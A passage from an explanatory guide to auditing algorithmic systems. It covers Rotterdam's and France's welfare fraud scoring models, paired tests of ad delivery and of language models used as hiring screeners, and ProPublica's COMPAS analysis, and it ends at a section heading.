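To isolate one input, the reporters ran a controlled input test on the whole dataset rather than on a single record. For sex, they did the following:

1. They made two copies of the whole dataset.
2. They changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, leaving the other inputs alone.
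3. They ran the model on both copies, so that every person had two scores.
4. They compared each person's two scores, and the share of each copy that was above the top-10% line.

The corresponding standard is *controlled* (or conditional) statistical parity, where C stands for all the other characteristics and c for one particular combination of them:

P(flag | woman, C = c) = P(flag | man, C = c)

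In the copy where everyone was a woman, about 11.3% of people were above the line, compared with 9.0% in the copy where everyone was a man. Being a woman therefore made a person about 1.25 times as likely to be flagged.

Many inputs cannot sensibly change alone. A person can't be "not a parent" and have "two children", for example, so the reporters had to change both inputs together. They found more than 130 such dependencies by reading the city's code and inspecting the data. Rotterdam had also recorded a person's district as nine yes-or-no inputs, which the reporters tested as a set. For inputs with hundreds of possible values, such as days at the current address, they tried a few exact values, including 0, 10, 100 and 1,000. Ranges would have been less precise, because a tree may split people at a particular number of days.

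| Trait | Comparison of real groups | Controlled input test |
|---|---|---|
| Has not passed the Dutch language requirement | Almost 2 times as likely to get a flag | More than 1.5 times as likely as someone who passed 720 days ago |
| Parent | Over-represented by almost 1.7 | Over-represented by 1.09 (one child) |
| Woman | Average score 0.01 higher than men's | Average score almost 0.02 higher; a flag 1.25 times as likely |

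Most of the gap for parents disappears in the controlled test. Having a child raises the score a little, and the rest of the gap comes from traits parents tend to share, such as having been in a relationship. Age has a much larger effect than parenthood or sex. Changing only age can move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with young people scoring highest.

The largest language result came from changing all the measures of Dutch proficiency together. Poor Dutch made a flag about 2.22 times as likely as good Dutch. Nobody could have worked this out from the city's list of variables, which ranks inputs by how much the model relies on them. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) reproduces part of that list. Age has an importance of 100, being a woman 9.90, and spoken Dutch only 3.84, in 49th place. The ranking doesn't show whether an input raises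 or lowers a score, and it spreads the effect of language over many small entries. Van Schie and colleagues still argue that officials could have found the bias before the city used the model by reading the list alongside the history of Dutch suspicion towards migrant mothers. That kind of reading takes little work, needs no model file, and can show an auditor which inputs to test first, but it cannot give the size of an effect.

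### Why the two tests can disagree

The average gap between real women and real men was 0.01, but it almost doubled when the reporters changed only the sex input. This looks odd at first because controlling for other traits usually shrinks a gap, as it did for parents.

The controlled test and the comparison of real groups gave different results because something else about the women in the data was lowering their scores. Lighthouse Reports suggests they may have had better Dutch. Suppose that being a woman adds 0.02 to a score and good Dutch subtracts 0.05, and that 70% of women and 50% of men speak good Dutch. Language then lowers the women's average by 0.035 and the men's by 0.025. The controlled test holds language fixed and gives a gap of 0.02, while the comparison of real groups gives 0.01. If the difference in language were large enough, men would have the higher average even though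 the model penalised every woman for her sex.

Something similar happened when the reporters repeated the work on invented data. Men were slightly more likely than women to be flagged in the simple comparison, but being a woman still clearly raised the score in the controlled test. An auditor who had run only the simple comparison would have reported a small bias against men.

The two results measure different things, so neither is more correct than the other. A woman can use the simple comparison to learn whether the city investigates women more often than men, and the controlled test to learn whether her own score would fall if the form said "man". A deployer needs both to decide what to change.

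### Combined profiles

People have many traits at once, and the effects in a model of this kind don't simply add up. Testing every combination of 315 inputs is impossible, so the reporters built a few profiles from traits that had raised scores on their own and from the lives of people they had interviewed. For each profile, they gave its traits to everyone in the dataset and counted how many scored above the line.

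One profile was a mother with money problems. The highest-scoring version, with children, a two-year relationship and 500 days of financial difficulty, was almost three times as likely to be flagged as a man with the opposite traits. Another profile was an Arabic-speaking man who was still learning Dutch and shared a home with three others in Delfshaven, a district where nearly 70% of residents have a migrant background. When people in the dataset were given his traits, about 16% scored above the cutoff. Part of the increase arose because caseworkers were less likely to write comments about the attitude of people with poor Dutch, and the missing comments raised this profile's score slightly.

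The reporters then combined the two into a migrant mother and compared her with a single Dutch man. When they gave everyone in the dataset the migrant mother's characteristics, more than 26% scored above the threshold for a flag. She was more than five times as likely to be flagged as the single Dutch man, which puts his rate at around 5%.

These ratios compare extremes. The reporters chose traits they already knew raised scores, so a large gap between a profile and its reverse was likely, and the figure of five does not describe the average migrant or the average mother. It does show how much a few traits, most of them outside a person's control, could change someone's score while the other 300 or so inputs stayed the same. The reporters also estimated that nearly half the dataset would be above a lower threshold, closer to the one for the city's whole welfare population. That estimate may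 be too high, because it applies the population's threshold to altered copies of people from the training data, whose scores already tended to be higher.

### Synthetic data as a check

A model can behave unusually on the records it was trained on, so the reporters wanted to repeat their tests on people who weren't in its training data. They had no other records, so they generated some with a *Gaussian copula*, a statistical method that estimates how each variable is distributed and how the variables vary together, then draws records of invented people with similar patterns. They required the invented records to follow the same 130 or so rules and discarded 137 that broke one. The remaining data had a quality score of 85.58%, which measures its resemblance to the original. Most findings held up, and the penalty for poor Dutch was even larger.

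Because the synthetic data describes no real people, the reporters could also share it and let others repeat the work. Versluis (2025), in *The Mathematical Validation of AI*, used it to train new gradient boosting models and tested them on 13 of the reporters' profiles. Small changes to the inputs or to the weight given to unusual records could substantially change which profiles were over-represented, and some of the changes narrowed the gaps. Versluis did not try to reproduce Rotterdam's exact model and had no verified fraud labels, so the thesis cannot show whether narrowing the gaps would have made the city's model less accurate.

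The synthetic data could not correct the absence of a group from the training data, because it imitates that data and would leave out the same group.

### Missing outcomes and missing young people

Rotterdam never released the labels that recorded whether an investigation had found fraud. Without them, the reporters could calculate selection rates but not false positive rates or false discovery rates, and they could not tell whether investigators found more violations among women than among men. Even with the labels, they could not have compared error rates fairly, because that requires people whom the city had picked at random, and the reporters did not know which records those were.

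The records had come from random samples, anonymous tips and themed investigations, in which the city might check every young man on welfare in one neighbourhood. Lighthouse Reports explains how this mix of sources could bias a model even if nobody intended to discriminate. If tips uncover more fraud than themed investigations, and women more often come to the city's attention through tips, the model will associate women with fraud.

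The training data was also unrepresentative. About half the people in it had the "fraud" label, compared with around 21% of those the city had picked at random. People under 27 make up 6.93% of Rotterdam's welfare recipients, so a representative dataset of that size would have contained about 880 of them, but this one contained 52. Age was by far the most important input, and the model gave its highest scores to the people with the fewest examples in the training data.

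The controlled test correctly measures the high scores the model gave young people, whatever data it had learned from. But the size of each effect is an average over the people in the dataset, and the average over everyone on welfare in Rotterdam could be larger or smaller. Changing a trait for everyone also creates some people who are unlikely to exist, such as a person over 60 with a young child. The model's training data may not have included anyone similar, but the score it gives such a person counts as much towards the average as a realistic one. Rotterdam also retrained the model every year. The reporters tested the version from 2020 and 2021, which shared 70% of its variables with the first version.

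The city's own documents show that the model was not very accurate. An internal evaluation found it only 50% better than picking people at random. If that refers to the number of violations found, and a random draw finds 21 in every 100 people, the model would find about 32, and the other 68 people would be investigated without a violation being found. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's performance graph for the reporters, called the model "essentially random guessing". Such a small gain in accuracy makes it harder to defend the gaps between groups as necessary for catching fraud.

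### Rotterdam's reply

Rotterdam accepted the findings and said it had reached similar conclusions in its own tests. It had suspended the model in 2021 because it could not remove the bias, even after changing the selection of variables four times. It agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, though it pointed out that some residents born in the Netherlands also have trouble reading and writing. It said it was working on a replacement "without any appearance of bias", but would not share the details.

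Rotterdam's code already contained a script to check whether people of a given sex, age, district or relationship status were over-represented in the top 10%. The handbook for the city's data scientists does not mention the script, and the city confirmed that nobody had used it. The city could have run this check itself before the model scored anyone.

### The French family benefits score

France's family benefits agency, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (Cnaf), has scored households since 2010 and now scores more than 13 million. *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine* describes Lighthouse Reports' 2023 audit with the newspaper *Le Monde*. Campaigners had already persuaded France's commission on access to documents that the agency should release old versions of its code. *Le Monde* then obtained the complete code for the models used from 2010 to 2014 and from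 2014 to 2020. In the code for the model in use at the time of the audit, the agency blanked out all but ten variable names. The reporters focused on the 2014 version.

That version is a *logistic regression*, a much simpler model than Rotterdam's. It has 33 variables, such as income and the age of the children, and each possible value has a coefficient between −0.81 and +0.89. The code adds up a household's coefficients to get a raw score r and converts it into a risk between 0 and 1:

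risk = 1 / (1 + e⁻ʳ)

A raw score of 0 gives a risk of 0.5. The curve is steepest there, so the same circumstance changes the risk most for households near 50%. Adding 0.5 to a raw score of 0 raises the risk from 50% to 62%, but adding it to a raw score of −3 raises the risk only from about 5% to 8%.

The reporters had the formula but no records of real households, so they tested it on made-up profiles. For each profile they fixed a few traits, such as having children and a low income. They set all the other variables to the values that gave the lowest possible raw score, then to those that gave the highest, and averaged the risk over the range in between. They treated 0.6 as the cut-off because 89% of the households that the agency's model flagged had a risk at or above it. A family with a stable income averaged 0.33. A person who worked and received disability benefits averaged 0.66, so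 those two traits alone put the average above the cut-off. Low income, divorce, children over 18 and a recent change in the family all raised the score.

The averages are weaker evidence than they look because they treat every raw score in the range as equally likely. Suppose a profile's raw score can be anywhere from −4 to 6. Its average risk is about 0.60, right at the cut-off. But if most real households with that profile have raw scores near −1, their typical risk is only 0.27. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that it did not know how the variables were related. For instance, parents of teenagers are usually over 34, and having teenagers and being over 34 affect the score in opposite directions. Separately from the test, the agency's own figures for 2015 support the general finding, showing that single-parent families faced more than twice as many investigations as their share of beneficiaries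 would suggest.

The individual coefficients don't depend on any such assumption, and some are strange. A household's score was lower if it had last emailed the agency less than two months earlier, higher if the email was three or four months old, and lower again at five months. A household with a risk of 0.52 could cross the cut-off because of the email's timing alone.

The agency also released overall results for more than 700,000 investigations that its model had started since 2019. In 35% of them the household had to repay money, and in 17% the agency owed the household money. The agency did not break these figures down by group, so the French audit had the same gap as the Dutch one.

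Cnaf did not answer the reporters' detailed questions. It replied with a general statement that the model sorts files by complexity and uses its variables "without discriminatory intent" and on statistical grounds. It gave no evidence for those grounds. Its director, Nicolas Grivel, confirmed to *Le Monde* that the agency had never audited any of its models for bias.

### What a simpler model saves the auditor

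In a logistic regression, changing one input moves everyone's raw score by the same amount. The French reporters could therefore read the result of a controlled input test for every household from the table of coefficients in the code. The Dutch reporters had to score thousands of people to learn the same thing about one trait, but they had real records and could compare real groups, which the French reporters could not do.

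The training data differed too. The French agency trained its models on households it had checked at random, so they should avoid the distortions that tips and themed investigations may have caused in Rotterdam. An auditor therefore has less reason to suspect that a French coefficient reflects which households the agency chose to investigate in the past, though using that coefficient to choose whom to investigate could still be unfair.

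### The French model of 2026

In January 2026 the French agency replaced its model and put the full code online for the first time, so outsiders no longer need to request the formula. Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) explains that the new version is still a logistic regression and that it leaves out sex, nationality, address and records of contact with the agency. Excluding those records would also remove the email rule.

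Campaigners who are suing to stop the scoring read the new coefficients within two weeks. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a court brief by a digital rights group and 14 other organisations, lists them as *odds ratios*. The odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not, and an odds ratio is the number by which a trait multiplies them. In the part of the model that covers older income declarations, the odds ratio is 1.9 for households where child maintenance (payments from one separated parent to the other) is possible, whether or not they declare any. This would raise a risk of 20% (odds of 0.25) to 32% (odds of 0.475). The model has no input for single parents, but the maintenance input is likely to pick out many of them.

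Higher benefits also raise the score. In the part of the model for newer declarations, receiving more than €1,400 a month has an odds ratio of 2.9. La Quadrature du Net calls this discrimination against the poor. Cnaf (2025) told its ethics committee that the effect was inevitable because most of the benefits are means-tested, and that the only alternative was to pick households at random. But part of the effect comes from the new model's target, which is an overpayment of more than €600 in six months. A household that receives less than €100 a month cannot be overpaid by that much. A target based on what share of a household's benefits was wrong would produce different coefficients, so random selection is not the only alternative.

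The court brief also describes an October 2025 study by the agency's statisticians. They scored all beneficiaries for 2024 with both the old and the new model, which neither group of reporters could do, and compared the top 5% of scores with the rest. Under both models, the top 5% over-represented lone mothers and households in which the claimant or partner had a non-EU nationality. The new model receives neither sex nor nationality, so a controlled input test would have had no such input to change and would have found nothing.

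Cnaf has told the court that its own study is not reliable or significant. One possible objection is that Cnaf checked only about 1.9% of households because of their score in 2021, well under the 5% the study looked at. La Quadrature du Net answers that the over-representation is very unlikely to vanish higher up the list. That is plausible but not certain. Cnaf could settle the matter by publishing the same comparison for the top 1%, nearly all of whom it checks, according to its ethics committee's minutes.

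The two sides also describe the scale of the scoring very differently. Cnaf emphasises that the model accounts for less than 1% of its 31.5 million checks in 2024. Most of the 31.5 million were automatic data comparisons that a household would never notice. Of the 2.5 million checks done on documents or in person, the model selected 6.5%, or about 160,000. Lighthouse Reports found in 2023 that a high score led to nearly seven in ten of the most intrusive checks, in which investigators may arrive unannounced.

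Lighthouse Reports has since analysed another model, Amsterdam's Smart Check, which the city designed to pick out welfare applications for investigation.

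## Testing a live system by varying what it is shown

Lighthouse Reports could run Rotterdam's fraud model on its own computers, but most deployed systems stay on the deployer's servers. Outsiders can interact with them only through ordinary use, such as typing a search, submitting a CV or buying an advertisement. An auditor can still run controlled input tests this way, but has to send the paired inputs to the live system.

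### Two applicants who differ in one trait

Civil rights researchers used this method long before it was applied to software. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces it to economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, who developed it in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In the in-person version, hired testers of different races give the same landlord the same story about their income and needs. But two testers always differ in more than race, and testers who expect discrimination may behave in ways that bring it about.

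A correspondence test avoids both problems by using documents instead of people. The researcher writes two equivalent CVs, tosses a coin to decide which gets the name "Emily" and which gets "Lakisha", sends them to employers and counts the replies. Across many employers, the coin tosses even out any remaining differences between the CVs, so the gap in reply rates measures the effect of the name. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) used this method with 36,880 applications from invented graduates, four for each of 9,220 job postings.

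Housing and job tests sample many landlords or employers to estimate how common discrimination is. A software audit usually examines a single company's system, so running more tests only adds observations of that system. The result can identify a responsible company, which is likely to resist, but it doesn't show whether competitors' systems discriminate.

In an early example from 2013, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney studied the ads Google showed beside searches for people's names. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021), a review of 62 algorithm audits, reports that she analyzed 2,184 searches and found that ads suggesting an arrest record tended to appear with names associated with Black people. According to course slides from Penn HCI, such ads were 25% more likely to appear for Black-sounding names than for white-sounding ones.

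### Scripts, invented accounts and real users

Sandvig and colleagues described five designs for auditing a platform. One is the code audit, which Bekavac and Mayer carried out on X. The other four differ mainly in who sends the inputs. Bandy uses similar categories and adds the "carrier puppet", an invented user whose actions can affect real users.

| Design | Who sends the inputs | What the auditor controls | Main weakness |
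|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted queries (scraping audit) | A program that queries the system directly | The wording, timing and number of queries | Real users may get different, personalised results |
| Invented accounts (sock puppets) | Programs that pose as users | Each account's traits and history | The accounts may not resemble real ones |
| Invented users with real effects (carrier puppets) | Programs or researchers acting in a real market | The same, in realistic conditions | The test affects other people |
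| Recruited users (crowdsourced audit) | People who carry out set tasks | The tasks, but not the users' past behaviour | Cost, and differences between users |
| Users who share what they see (noninvasive user audit) | People using the system as they normally would | Only whom to recruit | Many possible causes for any gap |

Auditors usually have to accept less realistic conditions to gain more control. ProPublica's collection of Obama campaign emails, which was close to a noninvasive user audit, showed what real people received, but the journalists could not use it to separate the effect of age from that of donation history. They could have varied age alone with invented accounts, but an invented person has no donation history unless the auditor donates to the campaign.

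Sandvig and colleagues considered crowdsourcing the most promising design, partly because they expected computer misuse law to cause fewer problems for paid people than for programs. In practice, auditors have preferred scripts, and 11 of the 21 discrimination audits in Bandy's review relied on direct queries. Sandvig and colleagues warned that scraping makes causes hard to infer because it involves no manipulation, but whether a script manipulates anything depends on its queries. Sweeney's script varied the name, which made her study much closer to a paired test than to passive collection.

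None of these designs suits a benefits fraud model well. To test one, an outsider would have to submit false claims, which staff would then have to process. Public screening tools are an exception because using one does not open a claim.

### How Facebook chose who saw a job advert

An advertiser on Facebook chooses who is eligible to see an ad (*targeting*), and Facebook then decides which of those people see it (*delivery*). When the US housing department sued Facebook in 2019 over discrimination in advertising, the company replied that the department had "no evidence" that delivery contributed. To test this, Ali, Korolova and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads of their own, which people saw millions of times (*Discrimination through optimization*, 2019).

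Whenever Facebook has space to show a user an ad, it holds an auction among the ads whose target audience includes that user. The winner depends on each advertiser's bid and on Facebook's estimates of how often people will respond to the ad and how relevant it is to the user. An ad could therefore reach mostly men because of the advertiser's targeting, higher bids from rival advertisers for women, the way users react to the ad, or Facebook's own predictions.

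To separate these causes, Ali and colleagues ran different ads at the same time, with the same target audience, budget and bidding settings. Neither targeting nor competition could explain a difference between the ads, because every ad faced the same rival bids for the same people. If Facebook ignored what an ad was about, all the ads should have reached similar mixes of people. The researchers compared the ads with one another rather than with a 50:50 split, because men and women may use Facebook at different times, which could make the mix uneven for every ad.

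The budgets had to match because budget alone can change who sees an ad. In a separate test, the researchers ran one ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50, and men made up over 55% of the audience at the lowest budgets and under 45% at the highest. This fits the explanation that women cost more to reach, so an advertiser with a small budget loses more of the auctions for them.

Facebook reported the gender and region of the people who saw an ad but not their race, so the researchers had to infer it. They used North Carolina's public voter records, which include race, to upload a list of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others. The region Facebook reported then indicated a viewer's race. About 10% of deliveries fell outside the chosen regions, so they could not assign a race to those viewers.

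They then ran ads for 11 kinds of job for 24 hours, using five pictures for each. The audience for lumber jobs was 90% male and 72% white, while the audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85% female. Ads for taxi companies reached an audience that was 75% Black, and janitor ads reached one that was over 65% women and over 75% Black. Housing ads showed little difference by gender, but the Black share of their audience ranged from about 51% to over 72%, depending on the property. The researchers ran each housing ad twice, swapping which regions supplied the white and Black voters, so that local tastes in housing would not be mistaken for an effect of race.

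### Ads that only a machine could see

Ali and colleagues used ads for bodybuilding and cosmetics to examine whether Facebook was simply learning from clicks. If more men clicked on the lumber ad in its first hour, for example, the system might have shown it to more men in the second. The bodybuilding ad's audience was over 75% male, and the cosmetics ad's was over 90% female. Most of this gap came from the picture, and the gap was there from the start. After six and a half hours the researchers swapped the two pictures. Within an hour the gender proportions had reversed, with no significant change in how often men and women clicked.

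They then took five photographs likely to appeal to men and five likely to appeal to women, and made each 98% transparent. People saw a white square, but the file still contained the image. Among all US users, the audience was about 60% male for the "male" pictures and about 45% male for the "female" ones. The visible versions gave similar results. Viewers could not have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook must have been classifying the images automatically and using the result to choose the audience.

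These experiments showed that advertisers' choices are not the only cause of skewed audiences. The researchers studied only the ads they ran themselves, so their results do not show how Facebook delivers job or housing ads in general.

### Recent tests of ad delivery

Google's system can show the same ad to different audiences depending on what the advertiser asks it to maximise. In 2024 a US state agency used Google Search to advertise help for small businesses, and wanted to reach men and women equally. It ran two campaigns with the same ads, keywords, targeting and average daily budget of $65. It set one to maximise clicks on the ad and the other to maximise "conversions", meaning further clicks on a useful link on the agency's website.

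*Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) analysed 31 weeks of results. Among users whom Google had labelled male or female, men accounted for 55.0% of views in the clicks campaign (99% confidence interval 54.8% to 55.4%) and 48.6% in the conversions campaign (48.0% to 49.1%), so chance is unlikely to explain the gap of 6.4 points. Men clicked on the ad more often in the clicks campaign, while women were slightly more likely to convert in the conversions campaign. A system that looks for the people most likely to do what the advertiser wants might therefore find more men in the first campaign and more women in the second. Corpus and Koenecke offer this as a hypothesis because they could not see Google's auctions.

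This comparison is less tightly controlled than the Facebook one. A marketing firm set up the campaigns to advertise the service, not to run an experiment, and the two campaigns could bid on the same searches. The gender labels were also partly Google's guesses. The comparison is still useful evidence about a real public service, and it suggests that an agency can use a setting that doesn't mention gender to change who hears about its help.

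Another difficulty is that two copies of the same ad may bid against each other. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran 36 pairs of identical ads to test a correction that Meta, Facebook's owner, had since added to housing ads. They sent the two copies in each pair to separate lists of 30,000 people, balanced by race and gender. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and averaged about 1,500 views.

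Separate lists stop the copies from competing with each other, but each copy may then face different rival advertisers. The researchers therefore repeated every comparison on three random sets of people. In all three, an ad for a hair product reached an audience that was about 60% to 65% Black without the correction and 43% to 44% Black with it. Rival advertisers are unlikely to have produced such a large gap in the same direction three times by chance.

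Without an experiment, researchers have to adjust statistically for differences in content, competition and targeting. *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (Bär, Corso and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 110,000 ads from the 2024 European Parliament elections. After this adjustment, the male share of the audience was 6 percentage points higher for ads by populist parties. The sample consists of real campaigns and is far larger than an auditor could afford to buy. But the adjustment depends on how well those differences were measured, whereas an experimenter can set the budget and audience directly.

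### Language models as recruiters

Auditors can now send paired CVs to a language model instead of an employer. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports a test of 14 widely used models. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and decide, with a "yes" or "no", whether a candidate should get a phone interview. Each model received 24,024 pairs in which one name sounded Black and the other white. Thirteen models also received 48,048 pairs in which one name sounded male and the other female.

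Only one model favoured white-sounding names, and it also favoured male ones. Models that favoured Black-sounding names tended to favour female ones too. An employer could therefore reverse the direction of the bias by switching models, without changing the job description or the instructions. An audit of one model is weak evidence about a product built on another.

The models are widely used, but they are not complete hiring systems. A commercial product adds its own instructions and filters, and a recruiter may overrule it. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), which reports a test of eight AI platforms with identical CVs, gives the same warning about its results. It also points out that a system may look unbiased because it is bad at assessing candidates. A tool that gave every CV the same score would pass any paired test for bias. An auditor can check for this by adding pairs in which one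 candidate is clearly better qualified. A tool that cannot tell them apart is unfit for use, even if it treats the names equally.

Some hiring tools do not score CVs, so an auditor cannot test them by varying what a CV says. Pymetrics scores applicants on online games that measure traits such as risk tolerance and processing speed (Fortune, 2026). An auditor could change the name on an account, but this would not affect the score if the model uses only how a person plays. Men's and women's scores could still differ, and a paired test of names would not detect the difference.

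### How many cases a test needs

An auditor needs enough cases to distinguish a real gap from luck. Suppose the system selects a share *p* of each group and the auditor tests *n* cases per group. Each measured selection rate has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The variance of the difference between two independent groups is twice that, and its square root is the standard error. About 95% of the time, the measured difference will be within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. If the auditor wants this margin to be *d*, then:

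n = 2 × 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

With selection rates near 30% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives 2 × 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.0025, or about 645 cases per group. A margin of 2 points requires about 4,030 per group, more than six times as many, because the formula squares the margin, *d*.

If the true gap is exactly 5 points, an audit with a 5-point margin of error will miss it about half the time, because the estimate will fall below 5 and the interval around it will include zero. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the auditor needs about 1,320 cases per group.

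Submitting each CV in a pair, under two different names, can considerably reduce the number of submissions needed. Most pairs will get the same decision twice, and only pairs with different decisions contribute to the measured gap. Suppose the system selects only the first version in 8% of pairs and only the second in 3%. The gap is again 5 points, but about 165 pairs are enough for a margin of error of 5 points, which means 330 submissions instead of 1,290.

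Small studies can easily miss a difference between groups. *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes* (2026) reports a test of ChatGPT-5 with 24 invented Italian graduates, 12 women and 12 men. The model used significantly different adjectives for women and men (p = 0.002, where p is the probability of a result at least this extreme if gender made no difference). The job titles and job categories it suggested did not differ significantly (p = 0.27 and 0.38). But with 12 cases per group and rates near 30%, the margin of error on the difference between groups is about 37 percentage points, so these two results are weak evidence that the model treats men and women alike.

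Testing many gaps raises the risk of false alarms. Ali and colleagues could compare their 11 jobs in 55 pairs. At the usual 5% threshold, 55 comparisons would produce between two and three false alarms on average, even if Facebook treated every ad alike. They therefore divided a 1% threshold by 55 and required a p-value below about 0.0002. Most of the differences between jobs still met this stricter threshold.

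### When the test does not match real life

A large sample of unrealistic cases gives a precise estimate that may not apply to real people. Suppose a lender's model cuts the approval rate by 20 percentage points for self-employed women and treats all other women like men. If half of an auditor's invented applicants are self-employed but only a tenth of real ones are, the auditor will report an average gap of 10 points when the real one is 2. *P2NIA* (2025) shows mathematically that an auditor who does not know the makeup of a platform's real population gets a biased estimate of how the system treats it. The paper proposes that the platform and auditor work together, which raises Casper and colleagues' concern about developers who know the test in advance. An auditor working alone can still report the gap for each kind of profile, which does not depend on how common that kind is.

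Names can also convey more than the auditor intended. "Lakisha" may suggest class or age as well as race, so a gap in results between "Lakisha" and "Emily" includes all of these effects. Using many names for each group helps, particularly if the auditor checks beforehand what people associate with them.

Personalisation adds noise because a platform may respond to an account's location, device or past clicks. Two accounts set up to differ only in gender may therefore see different results for reasons unrelated to gender. An auditor can estimate this noise by running pairs of identical accounts and measuring how often their results differ. New accounts are easy to match because they have no history, but they don't show how the system treats people it has tracked for years.

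The auditor's settings can also change the size of an effect. In Ali and colleagues' test, the gap between "male" and "female" pictures was about 15 points when they targeted all US users but only about 4 points when they targeted lists of random phone numbers. They suggest the larger audience gave Facebook more freedom to find the people it considered relevant.

A live system may change between one test and the next. Facebook redirected its ads within an hour of the picture swap, and a company may update its model without telling anyone. Running both halves of a comparison at the same time protects against this, but Corpus and Koenecke could not do so when they tried to correct the skew in the Google campaigns. They gave equal budgets to ads aimed at men and ads aimed at women, and the male share of views in the clicks campaign fell from 55.0% to 52.2%. The original campaigns ran from April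 to November and the new ones for six weeks in January and February, so part of the change could come from the season or from an update at Google. The test itself can also change the system if the system learns from invented users' clicks.

### Costs to people outside the test

Paired tests work only if the people being tested do not know about them, so researchers cannot ask for consent. Employers spend time reading fictitious applications, and an invented candidate may take a real one's place on a shortlist. Ethics boards at two universities ruled that sending the 36,880 job applications did not count as research on human subjects, though the researchers agreed to keep the employers anonymous.

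Sandvig and colleagues argue that such deception is acceptable only when the question is important enough. They contrast discrimination tests with a 2001 study in which a Columbia University professor studied customer service by writing to New York restaurants and falsely claiming that their food had poisoned him. The owners of two dozen restaurants sued.

Auditors can reduce the burden their tests place on other people. Ali and colleagues linked every ad to a real website on its subject, so a person who clicked on a job ad found actual vacancies. They ran most of their tests with entertainment and lifestyle ads, and used job and housing ads only to check whether the effects carried over. Chatbots and scoring tools that answer a query without involving anyone else are easier to test ethically, because no recruiter spends time on an invented CV.

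### Knowing that a trait matters without knowing why

If two inputs differ only in a name and the system consistently treats them differently, the name caused the difference. The method is valuable because it requires no knowledge of the system's internals, but for the same reason, it doesn't show how the name affects the output. A single paired test would give the same result whether a CV scorer marks down "Lakisha" because it learned from recruiters who did the same or because it compares candidates with current staff, few of whom have similar names.

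Further experiments can eliminate some explanations. The transparent pictures showed that Facebook's skew did not depend on viewers' reactions to the image, but not how the image classifier worked or what data it was trained on. Ali and colleagues also could not say which features of their job and housing ads had produced the skewed audiences.

The mechanism matters most when someone has to repair the system. A larger budget may help if an ad reaches few women because rival advertisers bid more for them, but if the cause is the platform's prediction that women won't be interested, the platform has to change how it uses that prediction. An outside experimenter can measure the gap in delivery between men and women and check later whether it has closed, but often cannot tell which repair will work. Eticas Foundation's *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* therefore advises that audits without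 inside access should aim to find instances of bias, press developers to address them, and help regulators ask the right questions, rather than to assess a whole system conclusively.

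## Inferring rules from records of past decisions

Some systems give outsiders no way to submit a test case. For example, a county jail scores only the people it books, and a ride-hailing company sets pay only for licensed drivers. An auditor who can't run or query such a system may still obtain records of its past decisions and look for a rule that would have produced them.

*Confounding* makes it hard to infer rules from records. People who differ in race or sex usually differ in other ways too, and any of those differences might explain a gap between groups in the records. A paired test holds those differences fixed, but an auditor working from records has to adjust for them statistically. The adjustment can go wrong if the records lack an input that the system uses, or if the auditor assumes the wrong *functional form*, meaning the shape of the relationship between an input and the score.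 Researchers ran into both problems in a long argument over COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants.

### Two years of scores from a Florida county

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is commercial software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Its developer, Northpointe (now equivant), has kept the formula secret. In Broward County, Florida, most people booked into jail answered a questionnaire, and the software turned their answers into scores from 1 to 10. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

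Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), in *Machine Bias*, concluded that the COMPAS software was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. Through a public records request, the reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. When they checked 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, because Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, says in its guide that the score predicts a new offense in that period.

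The reporters treated a medium or high score (5 or more) as a prediction that the person would reoffend. Their counts give the following rates:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Medium or high score (selection rate) | 59% | 35% |
| Medium or high score, among people not arrested again (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
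| Low score, among people arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Not arrested again, among people with a medium or high score (false discovery rate) | 37% | 41% |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. When the reporters counted only high scores, the ratio rose to three to one. The table records arrests rather than crimes, so heavier policing of one group would make that group look more likely to reoffend.

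The reporters also made a mistake in assembling the data. Their criminal records ended on April 1, 2016, so they could not follow anyone scored after April 1, 2014 for a full two years. They kept those people if they had a new arrest but dropped them if they did not. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), this inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The story's best-known finding, about false positive rates, hardly changes when the mistake is corrected, because those rates are calculated only from people without a new arrest. The false discovery rate depends on the share of people with a new arrest, so the true figures are higher than 37% and 41%.

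### The developer's first reply

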